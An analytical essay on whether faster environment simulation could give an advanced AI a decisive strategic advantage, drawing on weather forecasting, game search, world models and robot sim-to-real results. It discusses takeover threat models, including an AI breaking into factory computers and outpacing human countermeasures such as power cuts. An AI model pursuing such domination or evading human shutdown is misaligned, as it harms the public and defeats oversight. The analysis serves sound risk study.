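# Would faster simulation of the world give an advanced AI a decisive strategic advantage?

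## What exactly is being asked?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over everyone else large enough to permit complete world domination. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed human intelligence, and is now also used by writers on AI and national security. An AI might get such a lead in several ways, such as through better weapons or control of most of the world's computers. It might also get one through prediction. If it could simulate events faster than they happen, it could test its plans in the simulation and carry out only those that succeeded there. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, argues that when agents compete with incomplete information, an effective way to get ahead is to predict the others' actions and the consequences faster than they can. The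 question is whether faster prediction would be enough for world domination.

### Simulation and the real-time factor

*Environment simulation* means computing how a physical or social situation would unfold, including under actions that nobody has taken yet. Weather forecasting is a physical example. A social example is a shop modelling how its customers would react to a price rise before deciding whether to make it.

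The *real-time factor* is the simulated time divided by the clock time needed to compute it. If a computer takes one hour to simulate the next 24 hours of weather, the factor is 24. A simulation runs faster than the world only when its factor is above 1.

Weather forecasting has been on both sides of that line. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician, worked through the equations of the atmosphere by hand, using observations from one day in 1910. By his own estimate he took six weeks over a six-hour forecast, according to ManUniCast's *UK Weather & Air Quality Forecasting Teaching Portal*, which makes a factor of about 0.006. He still hoped that people would some day "advance the computations faster than the weather advances", a remark that the meteorologist Peter Lynch quotes in *From Richardson to early numerical weather prediction*. In 1950 a team using ENIAC, one of the first electronic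 computers, needed about 24 hours to produce each 24-hour forecast. That is a factor of 1, and the team could just keep pace with the weather as long as the machine did not break down. Decades later Lynch and Lynch, in *Forecasts by PHONIAC*, repeated one of the ENIAC forecasts on a Nokia mobile phone. The phone finished the main calculation in under a second, a factor of more than 86,000. (The comparison flatters the phone a little, since the ENIAC figure includes the time spent punching and sorting cards.)

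For a single forecast, the first increases in speed bring most of the benefit. A forecast covering H hours at a real-time factor of R arrives H/R hours after the computation starts, which leaves H − H/R hours of notice. For a one-day forecast, a factor of 1 leaves no notice and a factor of 24 leaves 23 hours. Any further increase can add at most one more hour, so a much faster machine is useful mainly for running many alternatives or computing each one in finer detail.

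A computer's real-time factor also depends on what it is simulating. Takahashi points out that a simulation may run faster than real time when it concerns large-scale behaviour that involves no new physics. When the aim is to discover something about the physical elements themselves, the simulation must be finer-grained than the phenomenon under study, and it generally runs slower than real time. A computer that simulates a week of weather in minutes might therefore need months to simulate a microsecond of an untested material's behaviour.

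Fast simulation is also different from fast thinking. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's "speed superintelligence" as a mind that could do what a human does, only faster, so that the outside world would seem very slow to it. Such a mind might have no good model of tomorrow's weather, whereas a forecasting program has an excellent one but does not think.

### Speed, accuracy and starting data

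"Better simulation" can mean that an AI runs the same model faster, uses a more accurate model, or starts from better data about the present. These are separate gains, and the history of forecasting has fairly clear examples of each.

The phone example isolates the effect of speed. The phone ran the same equations as ENIAC, treating the atmosphere as a single layer on a grid of 19 by 16 points set 736 km apart, and produced a very similar forecast. ENIAC's forecast had underestimated how much a storm over the United States would deepen. A speedup of nearly five orders of magnitude does not correct an error like that, because the error comes from the model or the data, and the faster machine uses the same model and data.

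Improvements to the model have a different effect. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a global forecasting system from Google that improves on its predecessor by roughly 5% in the upper atmosphere, which the paper equates to about six more hours of forecast at the same level of skill. But adding detail does not guarantee such a gain. Lynch recounts that the first models to divide the atmosphere into several layers did consistently worse than the single-layer model, and American forecasters used the single-layer model when regular operations began in 1958.

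Richardson's failed forecast is the best example of why starting data matters. After six weeks of arithmetic, he got a change in surface pressure of 145 hectopascals in six hours, an absurd figure when normal pressure at sea level is around 1,000. Lynch rebuilt the calculation on a computer and got almost exactly the same number. When he adjusted the initial data so that pressure and wind were in a realistic balance, without changing the method, the change fell below 1 hectopascal. *HealDA* (2026) tests the effect of starting data on a modern forecast by running the same model from two estimates of the atmosphere's initial state, one made by a new AI system and the other taken from ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather. Errors grew at about the same rate from both, but the forecast from the AI system's estimate performed as though it had started from an 18-hour-old prediction.

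In weather forecasting today, waiting for data can delay a forecast far more than computing it does. Rasp and colleagues estimate that a WeatherNext 3 forecast becomes available seven hours after its nominal starting time. Six of those hours are spent waiting for input data, and at most one is spent running the model and sending out the results. Since the forecast covers 15 days, the real-time factor is already at least 360, but an infinitely fast computer would save at most an hour. Starting a new forecast from fresh satellite images every hour, rather than every six hours, gained two to three hours for rain predictions.

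It can be hard to tell which of these gains a poor forecaster lacks. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) adjusted an AI weather model, GraphCast, and its starting conditions in hindsight, using what the weather had done on 36 occasions. Adjusting only the starting conditions cut the model's error over ten days by 79%, adjusting only the model cut it by 76%, and adjusting both cut it by 80%. Either correction alone removed nearly as much error as both together, so the improvement did not show whether the fault lay in the starting conditions or the model. The starting conditions tuned for GraphCast reduced the error of another model, Pangu-Weather, by only 14%, which suggests that much of the tuning compensated for GraphCast's own flaws rather than making the data more accurate. An AI whose forecasts kept failing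 could likewise be unsure whether to rebuild its model or buy better sensors.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom, as quoted by Takahashi, defines a decisive strategic advantage as "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete ...". This leaves open how the holder would achieve domination. Takahashi makes the definition more specific and harder to meet by requiring the holder to have an effective countermeasure against every possible move by its opponents.

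The stricter version matters for a question about prediction because an AI could foresee a move and still be unable to counter it. For example, it might know to the minute when its opponents were going to cut the power to its data centre, but lose because it had no means of stopping them.

There is no agreed historical example of a decisive strategic advantage. Commenters on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post in the same reading group, proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Others replied that the Spaniards had depended on hostages, diseases they spread by accident, and large numbers of local allies. Another candidate was the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One objector doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled the Soviet Union, which had just survived losing much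 of its territory and industry. Neither winning nor having a terrifying weapon proves that a side had an advantage no opponent could have answered.

The advantage is also relative. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that what would have sufficed to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. Likewise, no particular real-time factor in simulation is decisive in itself, because much depends on what the other side has. The holder need not be an AI acting for itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a view in which advanced AI yields new weapons and other technologies, and through them a decisive advantage. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, asks whether the first country to develop human-level AI would gain "the ability to impose its will on everyone else". The question is much the same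 whether a government or an AI has the fast simulator.

### Takeoff

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, another of the reading-group guides, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, and the whole process could be over within a few years. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition may well be moderate by Bostrom's, so two people can argue about slow takeoff without noticing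 that they mean different things.

Cotra also finds the usual starting and finishing points hard to define, and prefers to look at physical technology. Suppose AI took over all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She would measure how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then made in each calendar year.

For a contest between an AI and its rivals, it is useful to distinguish a fast takeoff, which takes days or weeks, from a slow one, which takes years. The difference matters because people can build a chip factory or negotiate a treaty in several years, but not in a week.

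### The argument in five steps

Bostrom's own argument is about intelligence in general. Benthall restates it in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) as a series of propositions, among them that a system with enough intelligence relative to others will have a decisive strategic advantage, and that a rapidly accelerating rise in intelligence is likely to provide it. Benthall complains that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify. Simulation is a narrower ability, but its speed at least has a number attached. An argument from faster simulation to domination would go like this:

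1. The AI's model of its surroundings runs faster than the surroundings do, so its real-time factor is above 1.
2. Its forecasts stay accurate enough to act on for a useful length of time. That length of time is the *prediction horizon*.
3. Better forecasts make the AI more capable, because it can plan, practise or invent more effectively with them than without.
4. Rivals can neither match this gain nor neutralise it.
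5. The AI turns the gain into control before its rivals catch up. The time it has for this is its *lead time*: how long, by the clock, rivals need to reach the leader's present ability.

The conclusion needs all five, and "faster" supplies only the first. Speed may help with the others, but that takes further argument, and each can fail even when the ones before it hold. Lynch's computer reproduced Richardson's forecast far faster than Richardson could, and the result was just as wrong. The positions of the planets are predictable many years ahead, but knowing them gives nobody a decisive advantage. WeatherNext 3 is fast, accurate for days ahead and useful, but European forecasters have their own AI system, so whatever power good forecasts confer is widely shared. An AI company might keep its model to itself, though *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that competitors who can steal a model's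 weights, the learned numbers that make it work, may always catch up that way. Even if rivals can't catch up for six months, the leader gains little if it needs six years to build the machines its plans require.

All five steps must hold for the conclusion to follow, so moderate confidence in each leaves fairly little confidence in the conclusion. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. At 95% each, it is 77%. These percentages are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real probabilities. Even if a step failed, the AI could still be powerful and dangerous. It might gain a decisive advantage through theft, persuasion or an invention that required little simulation, but faster simulation would not be the reason.

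## How would faster simulation make an AI more effective?

A forecast makes an AI more capable only if it leads to better actions. An AI can use a simulator at the moment of decision, by trying out several actions in it and then taking the one that works best. This is *look-ahead*. It can also use a simulator beforehand, to practise a task until it performs well without simulating anything further. (Simulation can also stand in for some scientific experiments, which matters mainly for the speed of takeoff.)

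### Look-ahead

In look-ahead, an agent proposes some actions, simulates the results of each, scores the outcomes and takes the action with the best score. If someone else will respond, the simulation has to include that response and the agent's reply to it. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a chess program that may at first rate a move highly because it wins a pawn, then find in simulation that the opponent has a dangerous reply, and switch to a safer move.

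The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps simulated. If every situation offers *b* options, looking *d* steps ahead means simulating *b*^*d* sequences. A computer with time for *N* sequences can therefore simulate log *N* / log *b* steps ahead, and one that is *k* times faster can simulate log *k* / log *b* steps further. With ten options per step, a 1,000-fold increase in speed adds three steps. In chess, where a typical position has around 35 legal moves, it adds about two.

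That calculation assumes that the agent simulates every option, but good programs simulate only some of them. In AlphaZero, the game-playing system that DeepMind introduced in 2017, a neural network picks out promising moves and estimates who is winning, so the program can skip most moves and stop simulating well before the end of the game. If the network narrows ten options to three at each step, the same thousandfold speed-up lets the program look about six steps further ahead instead of three.

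Board games are a good place to measure the returns from faster simulation because the simulator is exact. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and each pair of models played 1,024 games. A model with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of the time. More search during the game also made a model stronger, until the gains levelled off. But each one-step increase in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so 1,000 times the computation would extend perfect play by only three sizes, for example from 6 by 6 to 9 by 9.

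Braun's chess results cover a much wider range of search. Braun trained a network for two and a half days, then had it play 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, a strong conventional chess engine, with fixed limits on Stockfish's search. The ratings below are in Elo, the scale used in competitive chess. The last column gives the expected score from the standard Elo formula, counting a draw as half a win.

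| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over previous row | Expected score against previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 69% |

Searching ten times as much makes the program almost unbeatable by its former self when the original search is shallow, but only a moderate favourite when it is already deep. Part of this decline in benefit may come from how the program used its hardware. At the two deepest settings, it explored 4 or 16 lines of play at once, choosing each before it had the results of the others, which can make a search worse.

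In simpler games, running more simulations can stop helping. *AlphaViT* (2024) reports that a search program for Connect 4 gained nothing when it went from 1,600 to 3,200 simulations per move, and only about 30 Elo at 6,400. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar levelling-off when language models search through possible lines of reasoning, perhaps because the model struggles to produce distinct candidates. If so, a faster simulator would help little, since there would be few new candidates to simulate.

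### Judgement can replace search

A program that evaluates positions well needs less search. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a network of the kind used in language models to predict a strong engine's evaluation of each possible move. The program was rated 2,923 with no search, 2,988 with 100 simulations per move, and 3,209 with 2,000. The first 100 simulations therefore added 65 points, whereas Braun's weaker network gained nearly 800 from its first 100 searches. The two studies calibrate their ratings differently, so the gains are a safer comparison than the ratings. Schultz and colleagues point out that their program reached grandmaster level while considering about 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, which is comparable to a human player. AlphaZero used around 10,000 simulations, and conventional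 engines use up to millions.

It is much harder to make up for poor judgement with more search. Braun trained a second chess network with about one-thirteenth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Even at 100,000 searches per move, the smaller network rated 2,873, slightly below the full network at 1,000 searches per move.

Similar evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines. *Chessformer* (2026) replaced its network with one of about the same size but a better design, and the engine gained more than 100 Elo. That is nearly as much as Braun gained from the last tenfold increase in search. To plan better, an AI might do well to use its next tenfold increase in computing power to improve its judgement rather than to run its simulator faster.

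### Practice in simulation

An agent that practises in simulation attempts a task, receives a score, and adjusts itself so that the actions that led to good scores become more likely. After many repetitions it has a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. It can then use the policy in the real world without running the simulator again. Many copies can practise in parallel and pool what they learn, so the total experience per day matters more than the speed of any one copy.

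OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, is the best-known early example. By OpenAI's count, it played about 45,000 years of the game in ten months, a real-time factor of roughly 54,000 across all its copies. Practice on that scale is now cheap in games that are simple to compute. Braun's program played 3.25 million games of chess against itself in its two and a half days of training, on a machine rented for $43. If people took an hour over each game, that would be about 370 years of nonstop play.

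AlphaZero-style programs combine practice with look-ahead. During practice, the program searches before each move, and its network learns to predict which moves the search will rank highest. The improved network guides later searches better. Practice can also replace some of the look-ahead during play. Jones found that a Hex program with ten times the training computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. An AI with time to prepare can therefore do much of its simulating in advance and respond quickly when it has to act.

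### Learned world models

Chess and Dota come with exact rules, but nobody can write down complete rules for a kitchen or a city street. Researchers can instead train a simulator on recordings. This kind of simulator, called a *world model*, predicts what an agent will observe next given its actions, so the agent can practise inside it as it would inside a game.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft purely from recorded data. It practised inside its world model instead of in the game. The model runs in real time on a single graphics processor (GPU), but it has a short memory and predicts the player's inventory imprecisely.

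Google DeepMind's Genie models generate explorable worlds from a text or image prompt. Genie 3 produced about 24 frames a second at 720p, according to *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026). TechSpot reports that Google told a developers' conference the first release kept a world consistent for only a few seconds and the later version for around a minute. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page describes that model as photorealistic and interactive in real time. Only selected testers could use it at its launch on October 28, 2026, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026).

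*Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) explains that generated worlds drift because the model builds each new frame on frames it generated earlier, so its errors compound. The drift is getting slower. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) presents an open model that generated an hour of continuous, coherent scenery. But the evidence of coherence is visual, and scenery can look coherent without matching what would have happened in a real place.

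Dreamer 4 and the Genie models simulate worlds at about real-time speed, which is fast enough for a person exploring them. To gain experience faster, an AI would have to run many copies of the model at once, each on its own hardware.

A world model can run far faster if it doesn't generate images. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) built a world model of a battle game between two teams of five heroes. The model represents each of the game's 206 units by numbers such as position and health, and has only 660,000 parameters. Together, the agents practising inside it took about 135,000 steps a second on eight GPUs.

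### Robots trained in simulation

Robots are the most direct test of whether simulated practice carries over to the physical world. The robots discussed here learned mostly in physics simulators built by engineers, and the results from 2026 vary widely.

*FetchMan* (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk to an object and pick it up without any real-world data. The physical robot succeeded in 73.3% of attempts. *DexSim2Real* (2026) reports an average success rate of 78.2% over six tasks, which included stacking objects, using tools and rotating an object in the hand. *AffordSim* (2026) tried five simulation-trained systems on a real robot arm, and the best averaged 25% over four tasks with ten attempts each. It put a banana on a plate in four attempts but hung a mug on a rack in only one. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reached 35%, also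 on four tasks with ten attempts each. The tasks are too different to rank the methods, but all of these systems averaged below 80%.

*Zero-HLM* (2026) compared simulated and real training data, again on a humanoid. After training on 100 demonstrations per task, the robot succeeded 43.3% of the time if they were simulated and 46.7% if they were real. Increasing the number of simulated demonstrations to 800 raised the success rate to 66.7%. Simulation had a bigger advantage when the researchers changed the robot's starting position, the table's location or the objects involved. A robot trained on a wide range of simulated set-ups then succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the one trained on 100 real demonstrations. In this experiment, a simulated demonstration was about as useful as a real one, and simulation helped by supplying more of them in more varied conditions.

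### The gap between simulation and reality

Every simulator has errors, and they become more dangerous when an agent searches for the plan that scores best. Suppose one plan in 10,000 looks excellent only because of a flaw in the simulator. An agent that tests 100 plans has about a 1% chance of finding one of these flawed plans. An agent with a simulator 1,000 times faster tests 100,000 plans and finds about ten. If those ten score higher than any sound plan, the agent will choose one of them and get a worse result than it would have with the slower simulator, despite predicting a better one.

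Something like this happened when Kieto trained a policy entirely inside the world model of the battle game and tested it in the real game after each update. In two runs, the policy improved until it won about 30 of 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates. None of Kieto's measurements inside the model gave a reliable warning, but the real games showed that the policy was learning to stop fighting. The model over-rewarded gathering experience safely, and the scoring penalised deaths, so avoiding battle looked like a good strategy.

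The world model was fairly accurate on the games it learned from but much less accurate on the new policy's games, where it predicted 1.79 times as many destroyed towers as there really were. This is a general problem with practising in a learned model. As the agent improves, it gets into situations that the original data did not cover, and the model's accuracy on the old data is a poor guide to its accuracy there.

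A simulation can also be consistent but wrong. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) used a language model to simulate ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. An agent completed 97% of its tasks in this simulation. When the researchers replayed the same actions in the actual ALFWorld, only 3% succeeded. The language model could make up the result of an action and keep later results consistent with it, so the agent reached its goal in a simulated house that didn't match the one in ALFWorld.

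*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the problem is very hard to rule out. A world model is *exploitable* if one policy has a higher expected total reward than another in the model but a lower one in the world, where later rewards count for less toward the total. When the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, such as all those that may change over time, the model is exploitable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the world does, apart from trivial cases in which every policy scores the same.

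The theorem does not show that an agent will find such a pair, or that the mistake will be costly. Ranking two nearly equal plans in the wrong order does little harm. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead the agent plans, within which a relaxed form of exploitation cannot occur.

### Narrowing the gap

An agent can limit the damage from its model's errors by looking only a short way ahead, acting, observing what happened and planning again. *Dream-MPC* (2026) did this on a simulated task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, and the agent's predicted rewards stayed close to the ones it received. The authors think the short horizon and constant replanning probably explain this. Practising in imagination offers less protection because, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out, it passes the model's errors into the agent's policy, whereas planning uses the model's predictions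 to choose the next action.

Another remedy is to vary the simulation. If the friction, lighting and weights of objects change from one trial to the next, a policy that depends on the quirks of one version will fail in the others. *DexSim2Real* tested how much this achieves. With ordinary random variation, a robot succeeded at picking up and placing objects 93.2% of the time in simulation but 71.5% in reality. The paper's own system, in which a large AI model guides the variation using feedback on how realistic the images look, scored 96.8% in simulation and 92.3% in reality. That cut the gap from 21.7 percentage points to 4.5. (The system also drew on several kinds of sensor, so the variation may not deserve all the credit.)

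Varied training does not remove every hidden dependence. In *FetchMan*, replacing the part of the system that interprets camera images lowered success in simulation from 67% to 42%. On the real robot, the modified system never completed the full task of walking to the object and picking it up, a failure that the simulated results alone would not have predicted.

Data from the real environment can correct the simulator. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* built a second version of ALFWorld by reconstructing its rules from records of real interactions. The agent succeeded less often in this version (88%), but 85% of its runs also worked in the actual environment. DayDreamer, an earlier system that *Physical AI* describes, similarly updated its world model with new experience from physical robots as its policy changed.

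Kieto's correction worked in a similar way. The latest policy kept playing real games, and the world model kept learning from them. Its count of destroyed towers came to within 16% of the true figure. With the training method otherwise unchanged, the corrected model raised the share of real games won by 9.2 percentage points. Kieto also stopped penalising deaths and held the policy close to the version that had done best in real games, which prevented the collapses. The final policy won 70.2% of its games from one side of the map, up from 33.7% before these changes. (It never won from the other side, but neither did its opponent when playing against itself.)

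The policy was still weak where the model was inaccurate. The model reproduced only 17% of the real stuns (attacks that briefly disable an opponent), and heroes in the simulation died far too rarely. In real games, the policy was good at destroying towers, but its heroes seldom fought together and rarely stunned anyone before a kill.

All this took about 46,000 real games, most of them used to decide which version of the policy to keep. They were cheap because the "real" environment was itself a computer game, and the cloud computing for the whole project cost $382. If each trial took an hour on a physical robot, 46,000 trials would take more than five years, however fast the simulator was.

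## How much does speed relative to humans and rivals matter?

A faster simulator does not shorten an hour-long robot trial. An AI's gain from speed therefore depends partly on how fast everything around it operates, including machines, institutions and other AIs. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines an agent interacting with an environment and asks what changes when one or both speed up.

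If an AI and its rivals speed up equally, they interact exactly as before, only sooner. Hutter gives the example of a simulated society running on a computer that keeps getting faster. Its inhabitants would notice no change in their own lives, but if they could see the real world, it would seem to slow down.

When only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information for each action it takes. Hutter compares this to having colleagues who answer more quickly. A worker with such colleagues gets more done and makes better-informed decisions, up to the limit of what one person can take in.

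If only the agent speeds up, it can think for longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions. But it also becomes "deprived of information", in Hutter's words, because fewer observations reach it per hour of its own time. For an AI that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, hourly satellite images would arrive about six weeks apart by its own clock. It could run thousands of forecasts from each image, but it could not see a storm that formed between images until the next one arrived.

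Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much thought can get out of a little information. The limit is lower for some tasks than for others. In noughts and crosses, a perfect strategy is easy to find, and a player who thinks a million times faster cannot improve on it. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no real computer could find it by searching every game to the end, so extra thinking keeps helping. In poker, a player with a year to consider each hand would play better than one with a minute, but would still not know the opponent's cards.

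### How fast does AI think?

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected that within a few years there would be enough computing power to run up to 100 million "human-equivalent" AI researchers, and possibly to speed them up as well, according to *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2*. An anonymous set of notes on the essays, also titled *Situational Awareness*, gives the AI researchers' speed as 100 times that of a human.

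Adding more researchers can't always substitute for making each one faster. A hundred million researchers at human speed do as much total work as one million at 100 times human speed. But if a chain of reasoning would take one person 100 days, and each step depends on the one before, only the faster researchers could finish it in a day. Similarly, a thousand copies of an AI can test a thousand plans at once, but they do much less to speed up a single simulated future, because the computer has to calculate each day before it can calculate the next.

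*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post written when Nvidia's H100 was the newest AI chip, explains that a GPU's clock speed doesn't show how fast an AI thinks, because a GPU does nothing useful in a single tick. On the A100, the H100's predecessor, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. Multiplying two matrices, the basic operation in a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work efficiently. Some people have estimated that AI thinks at least ten million times faster than humans because a GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while synapses in the brain typically fire 1 to 100 times a second. That estimate wrongly treats each tick as a useful step of thought.

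A typical large language model does around 200 of these multiplications, one after another, to produce each token (a word or part of a word). At 100 microseconds each, that comes to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. The post's author equates this to about 20 words a second, compared with perhaps one for a person typing quickly. On that measure, the AI is about 20 times faster than a human, not ten million times. (Typing speed is only a rough stand-in for thinking speed, since people can think faster than they type.)

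The figure of 50 tokens a second is still roughly right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produces 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), and has a fast mode that runs at about 2.5 times that speed. DeepSeek's largest model produces 78.1 tokens a second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* (2026). These models are much more capable than the ones the post described, but they don't write much faster. Developers can trade quality for speed by giving a model fewer layers, so they have probably used most of the improvement in hardware to make answers better rather than faster.

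Current models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so their time per task is a better guide to how fast they work than their output speed. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, the top-ranked model, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, scores 65 for intelligence, takes 41.5 minutes per task, and needs more than three minutes to begin its answer. Every model with a recorded time that scores 50 or more takes at least ten minutes, and no model that finishes in under five minutes scores above 36. But taking longer doesn't guarantee a high score, since Upstage's Solar Pro 4 takes over an hour per task and scores only 14.

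The leaderboard does not time people on the same tasks. If one of those tasks would take a person an eight-hour day, Fable's 41.5 minutes would be about 12 times human speed. An AI can also match human quality without being faster. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, ran on a supercomputer. A commenter on the clock-speed post points out that chess programs on ordinary computers at the time could play at that level only by taking far longer over each move than a human champion.

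Specialised hardware could make AI think much faster. Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, estimates that a model with its own circuit for every connection could run about a million times faster than the brain, but would need roughly 2,400 times as much hardware as GPT-4 was rumoured to run on at the time. Someone objects in a reply that a single chip of this kind for a brain-sized model would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over three microseconds to travel one kilometre, which would limit the chip's clock to around 300,000 ticks a second, or 300 times the rate the engineer assumes for the brain. The engineer answers that a real machine would use thousands of smaller chips with optical links. That would keep more calculations going at once, but signals would still take time to pass between the chips. The engineer also doesn't expect anyone to build such a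 machine soon, because slower hardware shared by many users earns more for the same silicon.

Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 times human speed is plausible, since Claude's fast mode already writes about 50 times faster than a person types. Claims of millions of times human speed have much less support.

### The decision cycle

An AI that thinks 100 times faster does not necessarily get things done 100 times faster. A *decision cycle* is one round of observing, thinking, acting and waiting for the result. If thinking (including any simulation) takes a time *T*, everything else takes a time *A*, and the AI thinks *s* times faster than before, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

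(*T* + *A*) / (*T*/*s* + *A*).

Suppose a project needs nine days of thinking and one day of acting. If the AI thinks 1,000 times faster, the nine days shrink to 13 minutes, but the one day remains. The cycle falls from ten days to just over one, which makes it about 9.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking could not make it more than ten times faster. (Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.)

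The gain depends heavily on how much of the original cycle went on acting and waiting:

| Share of cycle spent acting and waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

If acting takes up half of each think-and-act cycle, nearly all the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed. Increasing the speedup from 100 to 1,000 times is still worthwhile if acting takes up only a thousandth of the cycle.

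Writing software is near the bottom of the table because a computer can often run and test a new program within seconds or minutes. Trading on financial markets is also near the bottom, because an exchange can fill an order in a fraction of a second. But traders have used fast machines for decades, so an AI would compete there with other computers rather than with people.

Construction is among the activities most limited by the speed of physical processes. Builders usually wait 28 days for concrete to reach its rated strength, and a better plan does not make it set faster. Robots are quicker, but the engineer in the clock-speed discussion points out that even if a robot's brain responded a million times faster, its limbs could not move that fast and its cameras could not collect enough light for a new picture in the time between responses. Research that has to wait for experiments is limited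 in the same way.

Persuading institutions can take longer still. An AI might draft a law in a minute, but legislators have to read it, argue about it and vote. Some of this delay is avoidable. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends removing bureaucratic obstacles to the use of advanced AI in government, and educating people in advance so that they have less to learn when a decision is urgent. This would cut the acting time in governments' own cycles and help them get more out of fast AI. Letting an AI act without human approval would cut it further, but would clearly be risky.

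The formula may understate what a fast AI can do, because it holds the amount of thinking fixed. An AI that is 1,000 times faster could instead keep the ten-day cycle and do the equivalent of 9,000 days of thinking in the first nine days. It could also prepare a response to every likely result while it waits.

The formula also assumes that the number of cycles stays the same. If simulation lets an engineer build one prototype instead of ten, the project speeds up by a factor of ten on top of the 9.9, or about 99 times overall. This is probably the best argument that faster simulation could overcome slow physical processes, but it holds only if the simulator is accurate enough to replace the other nine prototypes.

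An AI could also choose plans that involve little waiting. It might break into the computers that run existing factories instead of building its own. It would then not have to wait 28 days for concrete to cure, although the factories' owners might still notice and switch off the power.

### Predicting an opponent's reaction

When the environment includes an opponent, the AI needs to know how the opponent will react. According to Takahashi, an agent can gain a dominant position through prediction only if it forecasts further ahead than its opponent's response time and the communication delays on both sides.

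Suppose a company's security team takes ten minutes to respond to an alarm. To predict that response, an intruder has to forecast more than ten minutes ahead, plus any delay before the alarm reaches the team or the intruder's commands reach their target. A five-minute forecast can show only what the team was going to do anyway. Against a government that needs three weeks to agree on sanctions, the forecast has to cover more than three weeks.

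When an opponent is slow, the AI has more time to act before the opponent does anything, but it has to predict further into the future to know what the opponent will do.

Slow opponents can also prepare fast reactions in advance. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, and a circuit breaker cuts off the current long before a person could reach the switch. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster than the people who designed these systems still has to face reactions that take a fraction of a second.

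### What if the opponent is an equally fast AI?

If two rival AIs both become 1,000 times faster, neither gains an advantage over the other. As in Hutter's first case, they interact as before, but faster. The rest of the world seems to slow down for both, so each might still outpace human institutions.

Fast AI rivals would also find each other harder to forecast than a human opponent over the same number of hours. Suppose a human opponent responds to events once a day. An opponent 1,000 times faster could respond about every 86 seconds, so a one-day forecast would have to cover around 1,000 responses instead of one. The AI could not simulate every possible sequence of 1,000 responses, so it would have to guess which sequences mattered.

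Simulating a rival also takes a lot of computing power. Suppose two AIs have the same hardware, and one uses half of its hardware to simulate the other exactly. The simulation would run at half the rival's speed, a real-time factor of 0.5, so the rival would make its next move before the simulation predicted it. To get ahead, the simulating AI would need more hardware than its rival, or a way to predict the rival's choices without reproducing all of its thinking.

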